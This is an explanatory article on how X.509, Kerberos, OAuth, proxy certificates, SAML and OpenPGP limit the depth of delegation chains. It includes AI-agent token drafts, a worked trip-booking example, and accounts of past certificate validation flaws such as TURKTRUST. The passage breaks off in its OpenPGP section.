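# Depth limits on delegation chains in X.509, Kerberos, OAuth and AI agent systems

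## What is a delegation chain, and what does limiting its depth mean?

In computer security, delegation means that one party authorises another to act for it, with both remaining identifiable. The second party may in turn authorise a third, and the third a fourth, forming a delegation chain. A depth limit makes a chain invalid beyond a set number of steps. Protocol designers have disagreed since at least the 1990s about whether to have one. Some put a maximum depth in their credentials, some state only whether further delegation is allowed, and some include neither. The question arose again in 2026 with AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and increasingly hand parts of those tasks to one another.

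### Certificates, tickets and tokens

Computers can pass authority to one another only in a form that the machine receiving the request can check. That machine, or whoever runs it, is the verifier, which checks the credential and allows or refuses the request. As a starting point for these checks, the verifier holds at least one trust anchor, a key or authority that it accepts without further proof.

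A certificate is a data structure, signed by a certification authority (CA), that binds a public key to its owner's name. Anyone who already has the CA's public key can check the signature and expiry date without contacting the CA. Chains of certificates arise because software starts out with only a limited number of CA keys, according to *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), the specification for using the common X.509 format on the internet. When an unfamiliar CA has signed a certificate, the software needs another certificate for that CA, and perhaps one for the CA above it.

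Kerberos is a protocol for proving identity on an open network, and its credential is a ticket. The key distribution centre (KDC), a server that keeps a secret key for every user and service, issues each ticket for one service and encrypts it with that service's key. The ticket contains the client's identity and a temporary key, which the client uses to encrypt a fresh timestamp. *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Neuman, Yu and colleagues, 2005) explains that the timestamp shows the sender is not an eavesdropper replaying a stolen copy.

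An application receives an OAuth access token when a user gives it access to, for example, a calendar kept by another company. An authorization server issues the token, and the application presents it with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes such a token as representing a delegated authorization decision. The token typically has a list of permitted operations, called its scope, and a short lifetime, which is one minute in the paper's worked example.

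### Alice's trip

Suppose Alice asks an AI agent to plan a trip to Lisbon. This agent, the orchestrator, divides the task and gives the flights to a search agent. An agent that receives part of a task is called a subagent. The search agent finds a fare that will be gone by evening, so it calls a booking agent, which asks the airline's server to reserve the seat. The server, which is the verifier, has no record of any of these agents and must determine whether the request was made on Alice's authority.

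Each delegation of authority from one party to another is a hop. Depth is the number of hops between the original grant and the party now using the authority. Here, Alice's grant to the orchestrator is not counted, so the orchestrator is at depth 0, the search agent at depth 1 and the booking agent at depth 2. Counting Alice's grant would be just as natural and would put the booking agent at depth 3. Protocols differ on this, so "depth 2" means little unless the reader knows where the count begins and what it leaves out.

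Width, or fan-out, is the number of parties to which one holder delegates directly. If the orchestrator also delegates to a hotel agent and a calendar agent, its width is three, but the chain's depth stays the same.

Under delegation, the airline sees that the booking agent is acting for Alice. If the agent instead impersonates Alice, the airline sees only her. Jones and colleagues write that the impersonating party is "indistinguishable" from the party it impersonates within the rights concerned. OAuth calls the party on whose behalf a request is made the subject, and the party making the request the actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) follows a similar business trip, also for an Alice, through several companies' systems. She remains the subject throughout, while the actor changes when a new party takes over presenting the token. Impersonation makes depth hard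 to limit, because a verifier that sees only Alice has no chain to measure. Some server further back may know how many agents stood in between, but the airline cannot tell from the token.

There is also the matter of what each agent gets. Alice might let the orchestrator read her calendar and spend up to €900 on flights and hotels. The orchestrator gives the search agent flights only, up to €400, and the search agent gives the booking agent one seat at €310. This is attenuation: passing on the same authority or less, never more. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, states the rule as

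C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

where C is the set of actions that a token authorises, each action being a tool together with the arguments the agent may give it. The two sets may be equal, so a holder who passes on everything has still obeyed the rule. It also follows that the search agent must hold permission to buy, even if it only ever looks, because it cannot pass on what it lacks.

### No control, a flag or a number

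Ellison, Frantz and colleagues (1999) were designing SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure), a kind of certificate meant chiefly for granting permissions rather than naming people. In *SPKI Certificate Theory*, they report that their working group split over three basic options for controlling delegation: no control, yes-or-no control, and control by an integer.

With no control on delegation, any holder of a permission may pass it on. The booking agent could call a payment agent, which could call a currency agent, and the airline would accept a request from any of them as long as every delegation in the chain was valid.

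Yes-or-no control puts a flag on each grant. In SPKI, the recipient may use whatever permission it receives, and if the flag is true it may also delegate all or part of that permission to others. If the orchestrator gives the search agent authority over flights with the flag set to false, the search agent may query fares, but the airline refuses a booking agent that presents the search agent's authority. If the flag is true, the search agent chooses the flag for the next party. Alice's own grant can therefore allow either no further hops or as many as the agents below her choose to allow. Ellison and colleagues give a military example in which the US Secretary of Defense holds the right to grant access through a network firewall. The Secretary passes that right to subordinates with permission to delegate it, they do the same, and eventually an enlisted man receives access for one specific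 protocol without permission to pass it on. The chain ends there because his superior set the flag to false, although nobody had specified how long the chain should be.

A numeric limit lets Alice choose how many times her authority can be passed on. If she allows one hop, the search agent may act but the booking agent may not. If she allows two, both may act, but the airline refuses any agent that the booking agent calls in turn. A limit of zero has the same effect as a flag set to no. A missing number can mean that there is no limit, as it does in X.509, where a CA's certificate has both a flag and an optional number. The SPKI group started with an integer but settled on the flag, partly because it saw no way to predict the right depth.

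### Two ways to write the number

Suppose Alice allows two hops. Her software can record this as a remaining count of further hops, which falls at each hop. It can also record an absolute ceiling, the highest position the chain may reach, and track the current position with a separate counter. Both forms appear in Internet-Drafts from 2026. An Internet-Draft is a working document, not a standard, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardises OAuth.

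Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization*, use a remaining count. A parent token with a count of *m* can have a child only if *m* is at least 1. The child's count can be any *n* with 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *m* − 1, and defaults to *m* − 1 if not stated. Niyikiza instead uses "an absolute ceiling, not a remaining count". The child's position must be exactly one more than the parent's and may not exceed the ceiling. The child's ceiling may be lower than the parent's but not higher.

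| Party | Remaining count | Position counter | Absolute ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Search agent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Booking agent | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two carry the same information, since the remaining count is the ceiling minus the position. Either way, a holder can tighten the limit for those below it. For example, an orchestrator that wants the search agent to be last in the chain can write a remaining count of 0 into the search agent's token or lower the ceiling to 1.

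The two forms are easy to confuse, and confusing them can allow too many delegations or too few. If a verifier read the booking agent's ceiling of 2 as a remaining count, it would let the chain run for two more hops, to depth 4. If it read the search agent's remaining count of 1 as a ceiling, it would bar the search agent, already at position 1, from delegating, and would reject a booking agent that Alice had allowed.

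A holder whose count is zero can still use its token but cannot validly delegate it further. The booking agent in the bottom row can still book the seat, as Li and colleagues spell out, but it cannot produce a valid token for anyone else. In both drafts, a holder makes the next token itself and signs it with its own key, without asking the authorization server. The booking agent could therefore still sign a token for a payment agent, but the airline's server would refuse the chain when the payment agent presented it. Where agents must get every new token from an authorization server, that server could refuse the request earlier.

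### What a depth limit leaves open

The depth of a delegation chain is the number of hops in it. A depth limit doesn't control how much authority passes, how long it lasts or who may receive it, so a protocol needs separate rules for those.

Niyikiza gives a sample pair of tokens in which several of these change at once. The first token is at position 0, lasts an hour, and lets an agent read two financial reports and search an index. The token derived from it is at position 1, lasts half an hour, and lets an agent read only one of the reports. The ceiling is 3 in both. If the delegating agent had reduced only the lifetime or only the permissions, the second token's position would still be 1. In Alice's case, an orchestrator with a depth limit of zero can spend the whole €900 itself, while a booking agent six hops down with authority over one seat can spend €310.

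"Who may receive it" covers both the service that will accept the token, which OAuth calls the audience, and the party allowed to act. Li and colleagues require every audience in a child token to appear among the parent's, so a token good only for the airline cannot yield a child token that works at Alice's bank. Jones and colleagues define an optional field that names a party authorised to act for the subject, which an authorization server can check before issuing a new token. A depth counter restricts neither the audience nor the acting party. It gives the same number to a booking agent Alice has used for years and an unknown one at the same place in the chain.

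A depth limit also doesn't restrict width, or fan-out, which is the number of parties each delegator can delegate to. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), a draft, sets a maximum depth, but its token format does not restrict fan-out, so it leaves that to the infrastructure that issues the tokens.

### Limits and records

A token can show how long a chain is without limiting its length. In OAuth token exchange, the token that reaches the airline may name Alice as the subject and list three actors, with the booking agent as the current actor, the search agent nested inside its entry, and the orchestrator nested inside the search agent's. Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors "informational only" and forbid the recipient to use them in deciding on access. Asor calls the nested list "history for audit, not enforced authority". A server that follows Jones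 and colleagues' rule treats a list of thirty actors the same as a list of three, provided that the current actor and the rest of the token are acceptable.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that the history records who each actor was but omits the constraints applied at each hop, and that the authorization server compiles it without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that delegated. McGuinness's draft makes the record more uniform across token types but deliberately lets each deployment decide which actors may act for whom. If Alice ends up with two seats to Lisbon, a record like this helps her find out which agents were involved, but it would not have made the airline refuse the second booking.

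Under Niyikiza's rules, which enforce a limit, a verifier must reject any chain whose counter skips a step or exceeds the ceiling, even if the signatures are genuine. A list of three names may give the verifier nearly the same information as a counter that reads 2, but an enforced limit obliges the verifier to act on it.

When a user of one organisation's Kerberos system, or realm, accesses a service in another, the ticket lists the realms involved in vouching for that user. Neuman and colleagues say that the service should check this list, or rely on its own key distribution centre (KDC) to do so, when deciding how much to trust the ticket. The list therefore affects the decision, but the service considers which realms appear in it rather than how many.

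## How do X.509 certificates limit the length of a chain?

A CA's X.509 certificate has a basic constraints extension, which contains a flag and an optional number. The flag, `cA`, indicates whether the certificate's owner is a CA, and so whether a verifier may use the owner's key to check the signatures on other certificates. The number, `pathLenConstraint`, limits how many more CAs may follow that CA in the chain.

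A certificate authority (CA) has the power to vouch for names. Browsers and operating systems ship with the keys of a set of root CAs, which serve as trust anchors. A root CA signs certificates for intermediate CAs, which sign certificates for websites or for further intermediates. The last certificate in the chain, usually a website's, is the leaf. Its owner can prove its own name but cannot vouch for anyone else's, except through proxy certificates, which have a separate depth limit.

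### The flag and the number

Under RFC 5280, the specification by Cooper and colleagues, software must not use a certificate's key to check other certificates unless the certificate has a basic constraints extension that marks its owner as a certificate authority (CA). A CA that certifies another CA for signing certificates must include this extension and mark it critical, so that software that cannot process the extension rejects the certificate. Versions 1 and 2 of X.509 have no extensions, so for those certificates software must either confirm by other means that the owner is a CA or reject the certificate.

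The number in `pathLenConstraint` is the maximum number of intermediate certificates that may follow the one containing it. The last certificate in the chain does not count towards this limit, and neither does any certificate that a CA has issued to itself. A CA with a limit of zero can sign certificates for websites but cannot create another working CA below it. If the number is missing, there is no limit.

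A limit of zero is therefore less strict here than it was for Alice's booking agent, which could not delegate at all. A CA with that limit can still certify a million websites, because none of them is allowed to sign certificates for others.

The last certificate in a chain doesn't count toward the limit, even if it has the CA flag set. It may belong to a CA, for example when software is checking that CA's signature on a list of revoked certificates. Software can therefore accept a website's certificate that wrongly has the CA flag set, even under a limit of zero. The limit takes effect only if the certificate's owner tries to use it to issue a certificate to someone else.

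A path length limit has meaning only if the certificate's CA flag is on, and the specification forbids CAs to include a limit when it is off. Software has not always enforced this. In *crypto/x509*, GitHub user m-j-jam (2020) reported that Go's library let programmers put a path limit in a certificate whose flag was off, and that the latest version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, was rejecting such certificates. Go's developers banned the combination, then had to correct the ban because it also stopped programmers from entering −1, which is how Go leaves the limit unset.

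### How a verifier counts

RFC 5280 sets out an algorithm for checking a chain. Software may use a different one if it reaches the same results. The algorithm starts with a path of *n* certificates, the first signed by the trust anchor and the last being the one to check. The trust anchor's own certificate, if it has one, is not part of the path. A counter called `max_path_length` keeps track of how many more intermediates the verifier will accept:

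1. Set the counter to *n*.
2. For each certificate except the last, check that the `cA` flag is on.
3. Unless the CA issued that certificate to itself, check that the counter is above zero, then subtract one. If the counter is already zero, reject the path.
4. If the certificate contains a limit smaller than the counter, lower the counter to that limit.

The verifier also checks signatures, dates, names and revocation. It subtracts one from the remaining allowed length before applying the certificate's own limit, so a CA counts toward the limits set above it but not toward its own.

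Suppose a root CA certifies an intermediate, I1, with a limit of 1. I1 certifies a second intermediate, I2, which signs a website's certificate. In a longer chain, I2 instead certifies a third intermediate, I3, which signs the website's certificate. Neither I2 nor I3 has a limit of its own.

| Chain | Certificate | Counter on arrival | After subtraction | After the certificate's own limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
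| I1, I2, leaf | I1 (limit 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| | I2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Leaf | 0 | Not counted | Accepted |
| I1, I2, I3, leaf | I1 (limit 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| | I2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | I3 | 0 | Rejected | |

The shorter chain passes even though the counter is at zero when the verifier reaches the leaf, because the check in step 3 does not apply to the last certificate. As with the agent tokens, the verifier rejects the longer chain at I3 even though I2's signature on I3's certificate is genuine.

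The counter's starting value of *n* imposes no limit by itself. A path of *n* certificates has at most *n* − 1 intermediates, so the counter cannot reach zero before the leaf unless a certificate sets it lower. The algorithm can therefore represent "no limit" without a special case.

The counter can only go down, so if I2's certificate contained a limit of 5, the verifier would ignore it because the counter would already be at zero. Under the stricter OAuth draft by Li and colleagues, a child token with too high a count is invalid.

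In the first section's terms, `pathLenConstraint` is a remaining count, but CAs further down the chain do not have to copy or reduce it. The verifier has the whole chain and does the subtraction itself, so I2 cannot lengthen the chain by leaving the number out of I3's certificate. This protection depends on the verifier applying the limits in every certificate above the leaf, which some software has failed to do.

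### Certificates that a CA issues to itself

A certificate is self-issued if the same name appears as both owner and issuer. CAs make these certificates when they change keys or policies. Suppose I1 has a limit of zero and wants to replace its key. It can use the old key to sign a certificate for the new one, with its own name in both places. A verifier that receives a website certificate signed with the new key can follow the chain from I1's original certificate to the self-issued one, and from there to the website certificate.

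This chain has an extra certificate but no extra CA. With three certificates in the path, the counter starts at 3, falls to 2 at I1's original certificate, and then drops to 0 because of the limit in that certificate. Cooper and colleagues exempt self-issued certificates, so the verifier skips the subtraction for I1's self-issued certificate and accepts the website. Without the exemption, the verifier would find the counter at 0 and reject the path, and I1 would need a new certificate from the root CA to change its key.

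The exemption covers only the subtraction. The self-issued certificate must still have its flag on, and any limit written in it still lowers the counter. BoringSSL, a cryptography library that Google maintains and uses in Chrome and Android, got this last part wrong. Its developers describe the fix in BoringSSL's *crypto/x509*, with a test chain that the old code handled incorrectly:

- a root CA with a limit of 2
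- an intermediate CA with a limit of 1
- a self-issued certificate for that intermediate, with a limit of 0
- a second intermediate CA
- a leaf

The limit in the self-issued certificate should have lowered the counter from 1 to 0, and the verifier should then have rejected the second intermediate. The old code correctly left the self-issued certificate out of the count, but it also ignored the certificate's limit, so the counter stayed at 1 and the verifier accepted the chain. If a CA had tightened its own limit while changing keys, software using that code would have ignored the new limit.

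Mozilla's verifier departs from the specification in the opposite direction, by counting self-issued certificates, which the specification exempts. Brian Smith, then a Mozilla developer, filed this as a bug in *mozilla::pkix counts self-issued certificates in its enforcement of path length constraints*, but he also pointed out that an intermediate CA can use the exemption to "clone" itself without involving the CA above it. For example, I1 could sign a certificate in its own name for a key that belongs to another company. That company could then sign certificates for websites, even though I1 has a limit of zero. The new certificate would name I1 as both issuer and subject, so a verifier that applies the exemption would not count it.

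RFC 5280 therefore limits how many differently named CAs can follow, but not how many keys they use or who holds them. Mozilla closed the bug as invalid, and developers of other verifiers have also chosen to count every certificate. Their software may reject a legitimate key change, but it prevents a CA from getting past its limit by reusing its own name. It is unclear how much either problem matters in practice, since Smith was not sure that anyone on the web relied on the exemption.

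### A limit in the root certificate

A root CA usually distributes its key in a self-signed certificate, which can contain a path limit like any other CA certificate. The basic algorithm does not enforce this limit, because the root's certificate is not part of the path and the verifier does not apply step 4 to it. Cooper and colleagues describe the extensions in such a certificate as recommended inputs and say software may process or ignore them. They allow a verifier to apply a path limit to a trust anchor by starting the counter at a lower value.

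Two verifiers can therefore follow the specification and disagree about the same chain. Mbed TLS, another library for encrypted connections, does enforce limits in root certificates. Android's source code includes the library's nine test chains for path limits. Four have the limit in an intermediate certificate, and for those Mbed TLS and the basic algorithm should give the same answer. The other five have it in the root:

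| Chain, starting from the root | Result expected in Mbed TLS | Result if the verifier ignores the root's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Root (limit 0), leaf | Valid | Valid |
| Root (limit 0), intermediate, leaf | Invalid | Valid |
| Root (limit 1), intermediate, leaf | Valid | Valid |
| Root (limit 1), two intermediates, leaf | Invalid | Valid |
| Root (limit 1), intermediate, self-signed intermediate, leaf | Valid | Valid |

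The last row also tests the self-issued exemption. It represents a former root CA that another organisation's root has certified as an intermediate. Websites with older certificates may still send the former root's self-signed certificate in their chain. If Mbed TLS counted that certificate, the chain would have two intermediates under a limit of 1, and those websites would stop working.

A root CA that wants every verifier to apply its limit should therefore put the limit in the intermediate certificates it signs. To allow at most one intermediate in a chain, for example, it would set a limit of 0 in each of those certificates. A limit of 1 in the root would have the same effect in Mbed TLS, but no effect in a verifier that ignores the root's limit.

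### Software that did not check the flag

On 5 August 2002, Mike Benham told the Bugtraq security mailing list that Internet Explorer did not properly check basic constraints (Benham, 2002, *IE SSL Vulnerability*). The owner of a website such as Benham's own thoughtcrime.org could get an ordinary certificate from VeriSign, a well-known CA, and use the matching key to sign a certificate for amazon.com. Internet Explorer would accept the chain from VeriSign to thoughtcrime.org to amazon.com without warning. Anyone who could intercept a user's connection could use this flaw to impersonate any secure site.

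Versions 5 and 5.5 of the browser accepted such a chain whatever the middle certificate contained. Version 6 rejected it if that certificate had the flag explicitly off and the extension marked critical, as certificates from another CA, Thawte, tended to. But VeriSign usually left the extension out, and version 6 then accepted the chain. Under RFC 5280, a missing extension means the chain must be rejected. Netscape 4 and Mozilla were not vulnerable, so the fault Benham described was in particular software. Tenable's *CVE-2002-0862* lists Windows 98 through XP as affected, along with Microsoft's Office, browser and email programs for the Mac.

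The same mistake turned up in Apple's iOS nine years later. Recurity Labs' *CVE-2011-0228 iOS certificate chain validation issue in handling of X.509 certificates* (2011) reports that the security company found the flaw while working for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. An attacker with any website certificate from a trusted CA could use it to sign another for a bank, or one with wildcards that matched a vast range of names. The flaw affected every app that used the system's own certificate checks, not just Safari. Apple's *iOS 4.3.5 Software Update*, which fixed the flaw, lists affected versions as far back as iOS 3.0 on some iPhones.

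A path limit would probably have made little difference to either flaw, because the limit is in the same extension as the flag and software that skips the extension checks neither.

### The TURKTRUST certificates

On 8 August 2011, TURKTRUST, a Turkish CA, mistakenly issued two certificates with the `cA` flag on that should have been ordinary website certificates. One went to EGO, the body that runs electricity, gas and bus services in Ankara. In a statement quoted at the start of Brian Smith's *Deal with TURKTRUST mis-issued \*.google.com certificate*, TURKTRUST attributed the mistake to a software error in the system that filled in certificates from preset profiles. SecurityWeek's *TURKTRUST Explains Snafu Behind Fraudulent Google Certificate* traces the error to a software migration that month.

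For over a year EGO apparently used its certificate only for its own servers. Then it installed the certificate and key on a new firewall set to inspect encrypted traffic. A firewall can do this by presenting its own certificate for each site a user visits. Normally only an organisation's own computers would accept such a certificate, because its staff would have configured them to. But EGO's CA certificate chained to a publicly trusted root, so browsers everywhere would accept what the firewall signed with its key. On 6 December 2012, according to SecurityWeek, someone or something at EGO used the key to sign a certificate for `*.google.com`, which covers Google's subdomains.

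Dark Reading's *Phony Google Digital Certificate Blocked By Browser Vendors* reports that Chrome detected and blocked the forged certificate on Christmas Eve. TURKTRUST revoked EGO's certificate two days later, half an hour after receiving Google's email. Microsoft said there were active attacks using the forgery. TURKTRUST visited EGO, found no evidence that anyone had stolen the key, and reported that EGO's staff denied making the Google certificate deliberately. The firewall change on the day of the forgery is consistent with an accident, but most of the account comes from TURKTRUST, which had made the original mistake.

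The forged chain ran from TURKTRUST's root to its intermediate CA, then to EGO and then to `*.google.com`. All the signatures were genuine, and both intermediates had the CA flag set. Under RFC 5280, a browser would reject the chain only if a certificate above EGO limited the path length.

TURKTRUST's intermediate certificate had no effective path limit. Before blocking the certificates, Smith ran the forged chain through a Mozilla command-line tool, which reported "Chain is good!" Mozilla's library did check path limits, according to *A few technical details about the case by TURKTRUST* (Sleevi, 2013), a Google engineer's message to the mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry group of CAs and browser makers. The intermediate certificate therefore cannot have had a limit of zero. Smith's test does not show whether it had no limit or a limit of 1 or more, because the chain would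 have passed either way.

A limit of zero in that certificate would have blocked the forgery. The counter would have started at 3, fallen to 2 at TURKTRUST's intermediate and then dropped to 0 because of the limit, and the verifier would have rejected EGO's certificate as an intermediate. Sleevi reaches the same conclusion and adds that a limit in EGO's own certificate would not have helped. Even with a limit of zero, EGO could have signed the Google certificate, because that certificate was the last in the chain.

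A limit of zero above EGO's certificate would not have affected ordinary visits to EGO's own servers, because the certificate was at the end of the chain there. The limit would not have hindered TURKTRUST either. The company's rules already forbade an intermediate CA to certify another, and when it later searched its database, it found only the two mistaken certificates. But browsers could not check a limit that existed only in the company's procedures.

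### Why CAs may leave the number out

After the incident, Gervase Markham of Mozilla asked on the mailing list whether the CA/Browser Forum should recommend path limits for intermediates that sign only website certificates. Sleevi saw no technical obstacle, since the main operating systems and libraries already supported path limits. Software that ignored a limit would accept the same chains as before.

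CAs had commercial reasons to leave the limit out of intermediate certificates. An intermediate with a limit is less useful to its owner than a competitor's without one. Some CAs also sold managed services in which a customer got its own CA certificate. If the CA's everyday intermediates had a limit of zero, it would have to sign the customer's certificate directly with the root key, which CAs normally keep offline, or add another layer of intermediates. Signing with the root key would make it less clear which policies applied to the customer's CA. Another layer could add one to three kilobytes to the data sent at the start of each secure connection, and possibly a round trip between browser and server.

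A limit also would not apply to intermediates already in use, and CAs rarely create new ones. Sleevi concluded that a recommendation might do little more than "make us feel good" unless the Forum or the browser makers made it binding.

Version 2.2.8 of the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, which took effect on 16 June 2026, requires the flag to be on in an intermediate CA's certificate but makes the path limit optional. CAs may omit the basic constraints extension from a website certificate. If they include it, the flag must be off and there must be no path limit. The title page of the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) shows proposed amendments to version 2.2.9.

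Since 15 March 2025, the rules have required CAs to run an automated check of each certificate's technical details before issuing it. This should catch an error like TURKTRUST's, where a website certificate has the CA flag on, but it can still fail if the system wrongly treats the certificate as one meant for a CA. Rick Andrews raised the same problem with TURKTRUST's own remedy in the discussion that Sleevi joined. TURKTRUST planned to compare each certificate with the profile used to make it, so a certificate made from the wrong profile would still match.

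A path limit does not share that weakness, because the CA sets it when it creates the intermediate, perhaps years before any mistake, and the user's browser enforces it. For the limit to fail, the CA would have to make a second error in a separate certificate. This is a good argument for a limit of zero on any intermediate that should not create other CAs. The argument is weaker where the CA might need to add a layer later, because raising the limit means replacing the intermediate's certificate.

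No recent published study seems to measure how many intermediates have a limit. The number of CAs that could make a mistake like TURKTRUST's is better documented, at least for the early 2010s. *Analysis of the HTTPS Certificate Ecosystem* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2013) reports 110 scans of the internet over 14 months, which identified more than 1,800 entities able to issue certificates for any website. Sleevi's argument about incentives suggests that many of their intermediates had no limit, but the percentage can't be derived from it, and CAs may have changed their habits since.

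## Which other protocols carry a numeric depth limit?

Proxy certificates are the exception to the X.509 rule that only CAs sign certificates. They let a person authorise a program, and let that program authorise another. They have their own numeric depth limit, separate from `pathLenConstraint`. SAML (logins), OpenPGP (encryption keys) and OpenID Federation (trust between organisations) also have numeric limits, but each counts something different.

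### Proxy certificates for running jobs

From the mid-1990s, research groups developed computing grids, which let a job use machines and storage belonging to several organisations. A job might need files from another site hours after its owner had gone home. It would have to prove to that site that it was acting for its owner, but giving it the owner's private key would expose the key to anyone who broke into the machine running the job.

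In 1997 the Globus Project introduced software that gave the job a short-lived proxy certificate instead. Tuecke, Welch and colleagues (2004), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Proxy Certificate Profile*, turned the idea into an internet specification, RFC 3820. Their main example is Steve, an engineer who wants a transfer service to move large files between his company's machines while he is offline:

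1. Steve unlocks his smartcard once, and its key signs a proxy certificate for a program on his laptop.
2. The laptop program signs a second proxy for the transfer service, which may wait until that night to start.
3. The transfer service signs a third proxy for the machine that holds the file, and another for the machine that will receive it, so that the two can identify each other.

When one program delegates to another, the recipient generates its own key pair and the delegator signs only the public key, so neither program sends a private key. No central server is involved. The resulting proxy certificate has its signer's name with one component added. It can be used to sign other proxy certificates but not ordinary ones, so a thief cannot use it to create credentials for another user.

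Tuecke and colleagues write that an unrestricted proxy "effectively impersonates" its issuer, because a server gives it all the issuer's rights. But the server still receives the whole certificate chain and can count the hops. The airline could not count the hops if the booking agent impersonated Alice in the OAuth sense.

### How the limits in a proxy chain combine

Each proxy certificate can contain a `pCPathLenConstraint`, the maximum number of proxies that may follow it in a chain. A proxy with a limit of zero cannot sign another. If the number is missing, that proxy adds no limit.

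The field exists only in proxies, and under the specification a person's own certificate has an unlimited proxy path length. So the CA that certified Steve cannot use this field to limit how far he delegates. Steve can set the first limit in the proxy for his laptop program, and each later holder can set a tighter one.

To check a proxy, a verifier first checks Steve's own certificate under the usual X.509 rules. It then works through the proxies below that certificate, keeping a counter as it does for CAs, but it applies each proxy's own limit before subtracting one instead of after. It rejects the chain if the counter is at zero and another proxy follows.

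Suppose Steve sets a limit of 2 in the laptop program's proxy and nobody else sets one. When the receiving machine checks the sending machine's proxy, the counter starts at 3, drops to 2 because of Steve's limit, and then falls to 1 at the second proxy and 0 at the third. No proxy follows the third, so the receiving machine accepts the chain. If the sending machine signed a fourth proxy for another program, the counter would reach 0 before the fourth proxy, and the chain would be rejected. As with CAs, the transfer service could not prevent this rejection by writing a higher limit in the proxies it signs.

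A limit of zero is stricter in a proxy certificate than in a CA's certificate, because the last proxy in the chain counts towards the limit. There is also no exemption for certificates that a party issues to itself. Every proxy has a longer name than its signer, so a holder cannot use Brian Smith's "clone" trick to add a hop that the verifier doesn't count.

The verifier counts certificates, whether or not they pass on any of Steve's authority. RFC 3820 allows an "independent" proxy, which has its own identity and inherits no rights from its signer, but still counts toward the limit. A separate policy field controls which rights a proxy inherits. In one example, Steve can use files A and B, and he signs a proxy with a policy that allows A and C. The proxy inherits access only to A, because Steve never had access to C.

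### What the limit was meant to stop

A proxy's private key is easier to steal than its owner's. The job has to use the key without asking for a password, so often only file permissions protect it. Tuecke and colleagues list the path limit among several ways to reduce the damage from a stolen key and describe one attack it can prevent.

A depth limit can stop an attacker from using one compromised job to start more jobs elsewhere. A job starter is a service that runs programs on a remote machine. Because a new job will probably need to act for its owner, the job starter may refuse a request unless the requester can delegate a valid proxy to it. Suppose Steve's running job has a proxy with a limit of zero, and an attacker steals the key. The attacker can contact a job starter at another site and prove possession of the key, but cannot sign a valid proxy for the new job, so the job starter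 refuses the request.

This works only if the job starter requires the requester to delegate a proxy to it. A file server that only checks that a request comes from Steve would accept the stolen proxy, whatever its path limit. To limit such damage, Tuecke and colleagues recommend a short lifetime or a policy that restricts what the proxy can do. The lifetime was especially important because the specification defined no way to revoke a proxy.

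The limit also restricts legitimate jobs. If Steve's job needs to start sub-jobs, he has to allow at least one more hop, and an attacker who steals the key can use that hop too. With a limit of 1, the attacker could start any number of jobs directly from the stolen proxy, but none of those jobs could delegate further.

To set a path limit, Steve also has to predict how many hops the work will need. Tuecke and colleagues claim that one advantage of proxies is that he does not have to know in advance which programs will take part. With the main alternative they consider, he would have to issue a certificate to each participant himself. Having to predict the number of hops brings back some of the planning that proxies avoid.

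A verifier can also set a limit. Tuecke and colleagues suggest that a highly secure resource might refuse proxies altogether or accept only one level of delegation. They also considered adding a record of who had delegated to whom, which would let a server reject any chain that had passed through a compromised machine, but left it out because they couldn't agree on what it should contain. A server can therefore count the proxies in a chain but may not be able to identify the machines that held them from the proxies' names, since the component added to each name can be just a serial number.

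Tuecke and colleagues describe the Globus software as the dominant security system for grids worldwide. Their assessment is not independent, because Tuecke co-wrote the 1998 paper they cite for its design. They give no figures on how often users set a path limit, and no later survey seems to have measured this.

### SAML's two counts

SAML 2.0 (Security Assertion Markup Language), published by the standards body OASIS (2005), lets people use one organisation's login at another. An identity provider, such as a university, authenticates a user and sends a signed statement about them, called an assertion, to a service such as a journal's website. The service may then rely on that assertion to issue its own to another service.

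The identity provider can limit this with a `ProxyRestriction` containing a `Count`. If the count is zero, the journal must not issue an assertion to anyone else based on the one it received. If the count is 2, the journal may issue a new assertion, but its count must be 1 or less. As in the OAuth draft by Li and colleagues, each new credential must carry a lower number than the one before it. The count is optional, and without one there is no numeric limit.

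SAML's count is harder to enforce than that of a proxy certificate, whose verifier sees every limit in the chain. OASIS treats the SAML count as a condition on use that never makes an assertion invalid, so the journal is responsible for obeying it. If the journal ignores a count of zero and issues an assertion anyway, the next service may see only the new assertion and have no way to know about the restriction.

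The service asking for the login sets the other SAML count, `ProxyCount`, in its login request. Suppose the journal sends Alice to a national login hub, which forwards her to her university. The documentation for SimpleSAMLphp, an open-source SAML program, defines the count as the number of such steps allowed between the identity provider that receives the request and the one that authenticates the user. With a count of 0, the hub would have to authenticate Alice itself. With a count of 1, it could send her to the university, but the university could not send her on. If the journal leaves the count out, there is no limit.

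SimpleSAMLphp lets administrators set `ProxyCount`, and Microsoft's *Saml2ProxyRestriction.cs*, part of the .NET library, has an optional count for `ProxyRestriction`. Developers could therefore use both limits, but there seem to be no figures on how many organisations did. OASIS's later *SAML V2.0 Condition for Delegation Restriction Version 1.0* defines a different condition for requests that pass through several services. This condition records the intermediaries in order.

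### OpenPGP trust levels

OpenPGP is a standard for encrypting and signing messages and files. It has no built-in set of CAs, so users can sign one another's keys to confirm who owns them. If Alice needs Carol's key but has never met her, she can rely on Bob's signature on it, as long as she trusts him to check keys carefully. Sequoia PGP's *Web of Trust* explains that a signature doesn't show how carefully the signer checked, so Alice has to go by Bob's reputation.

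Alice can record that trust in a trust signature on Bob's key, a feature of the current specification, *OpenPGP* (Wouters, 2024). The signature includes a level:

- Level 0 is an ordinary signature. Alice confirms that the key is Bob's but does not rely on his signatures.
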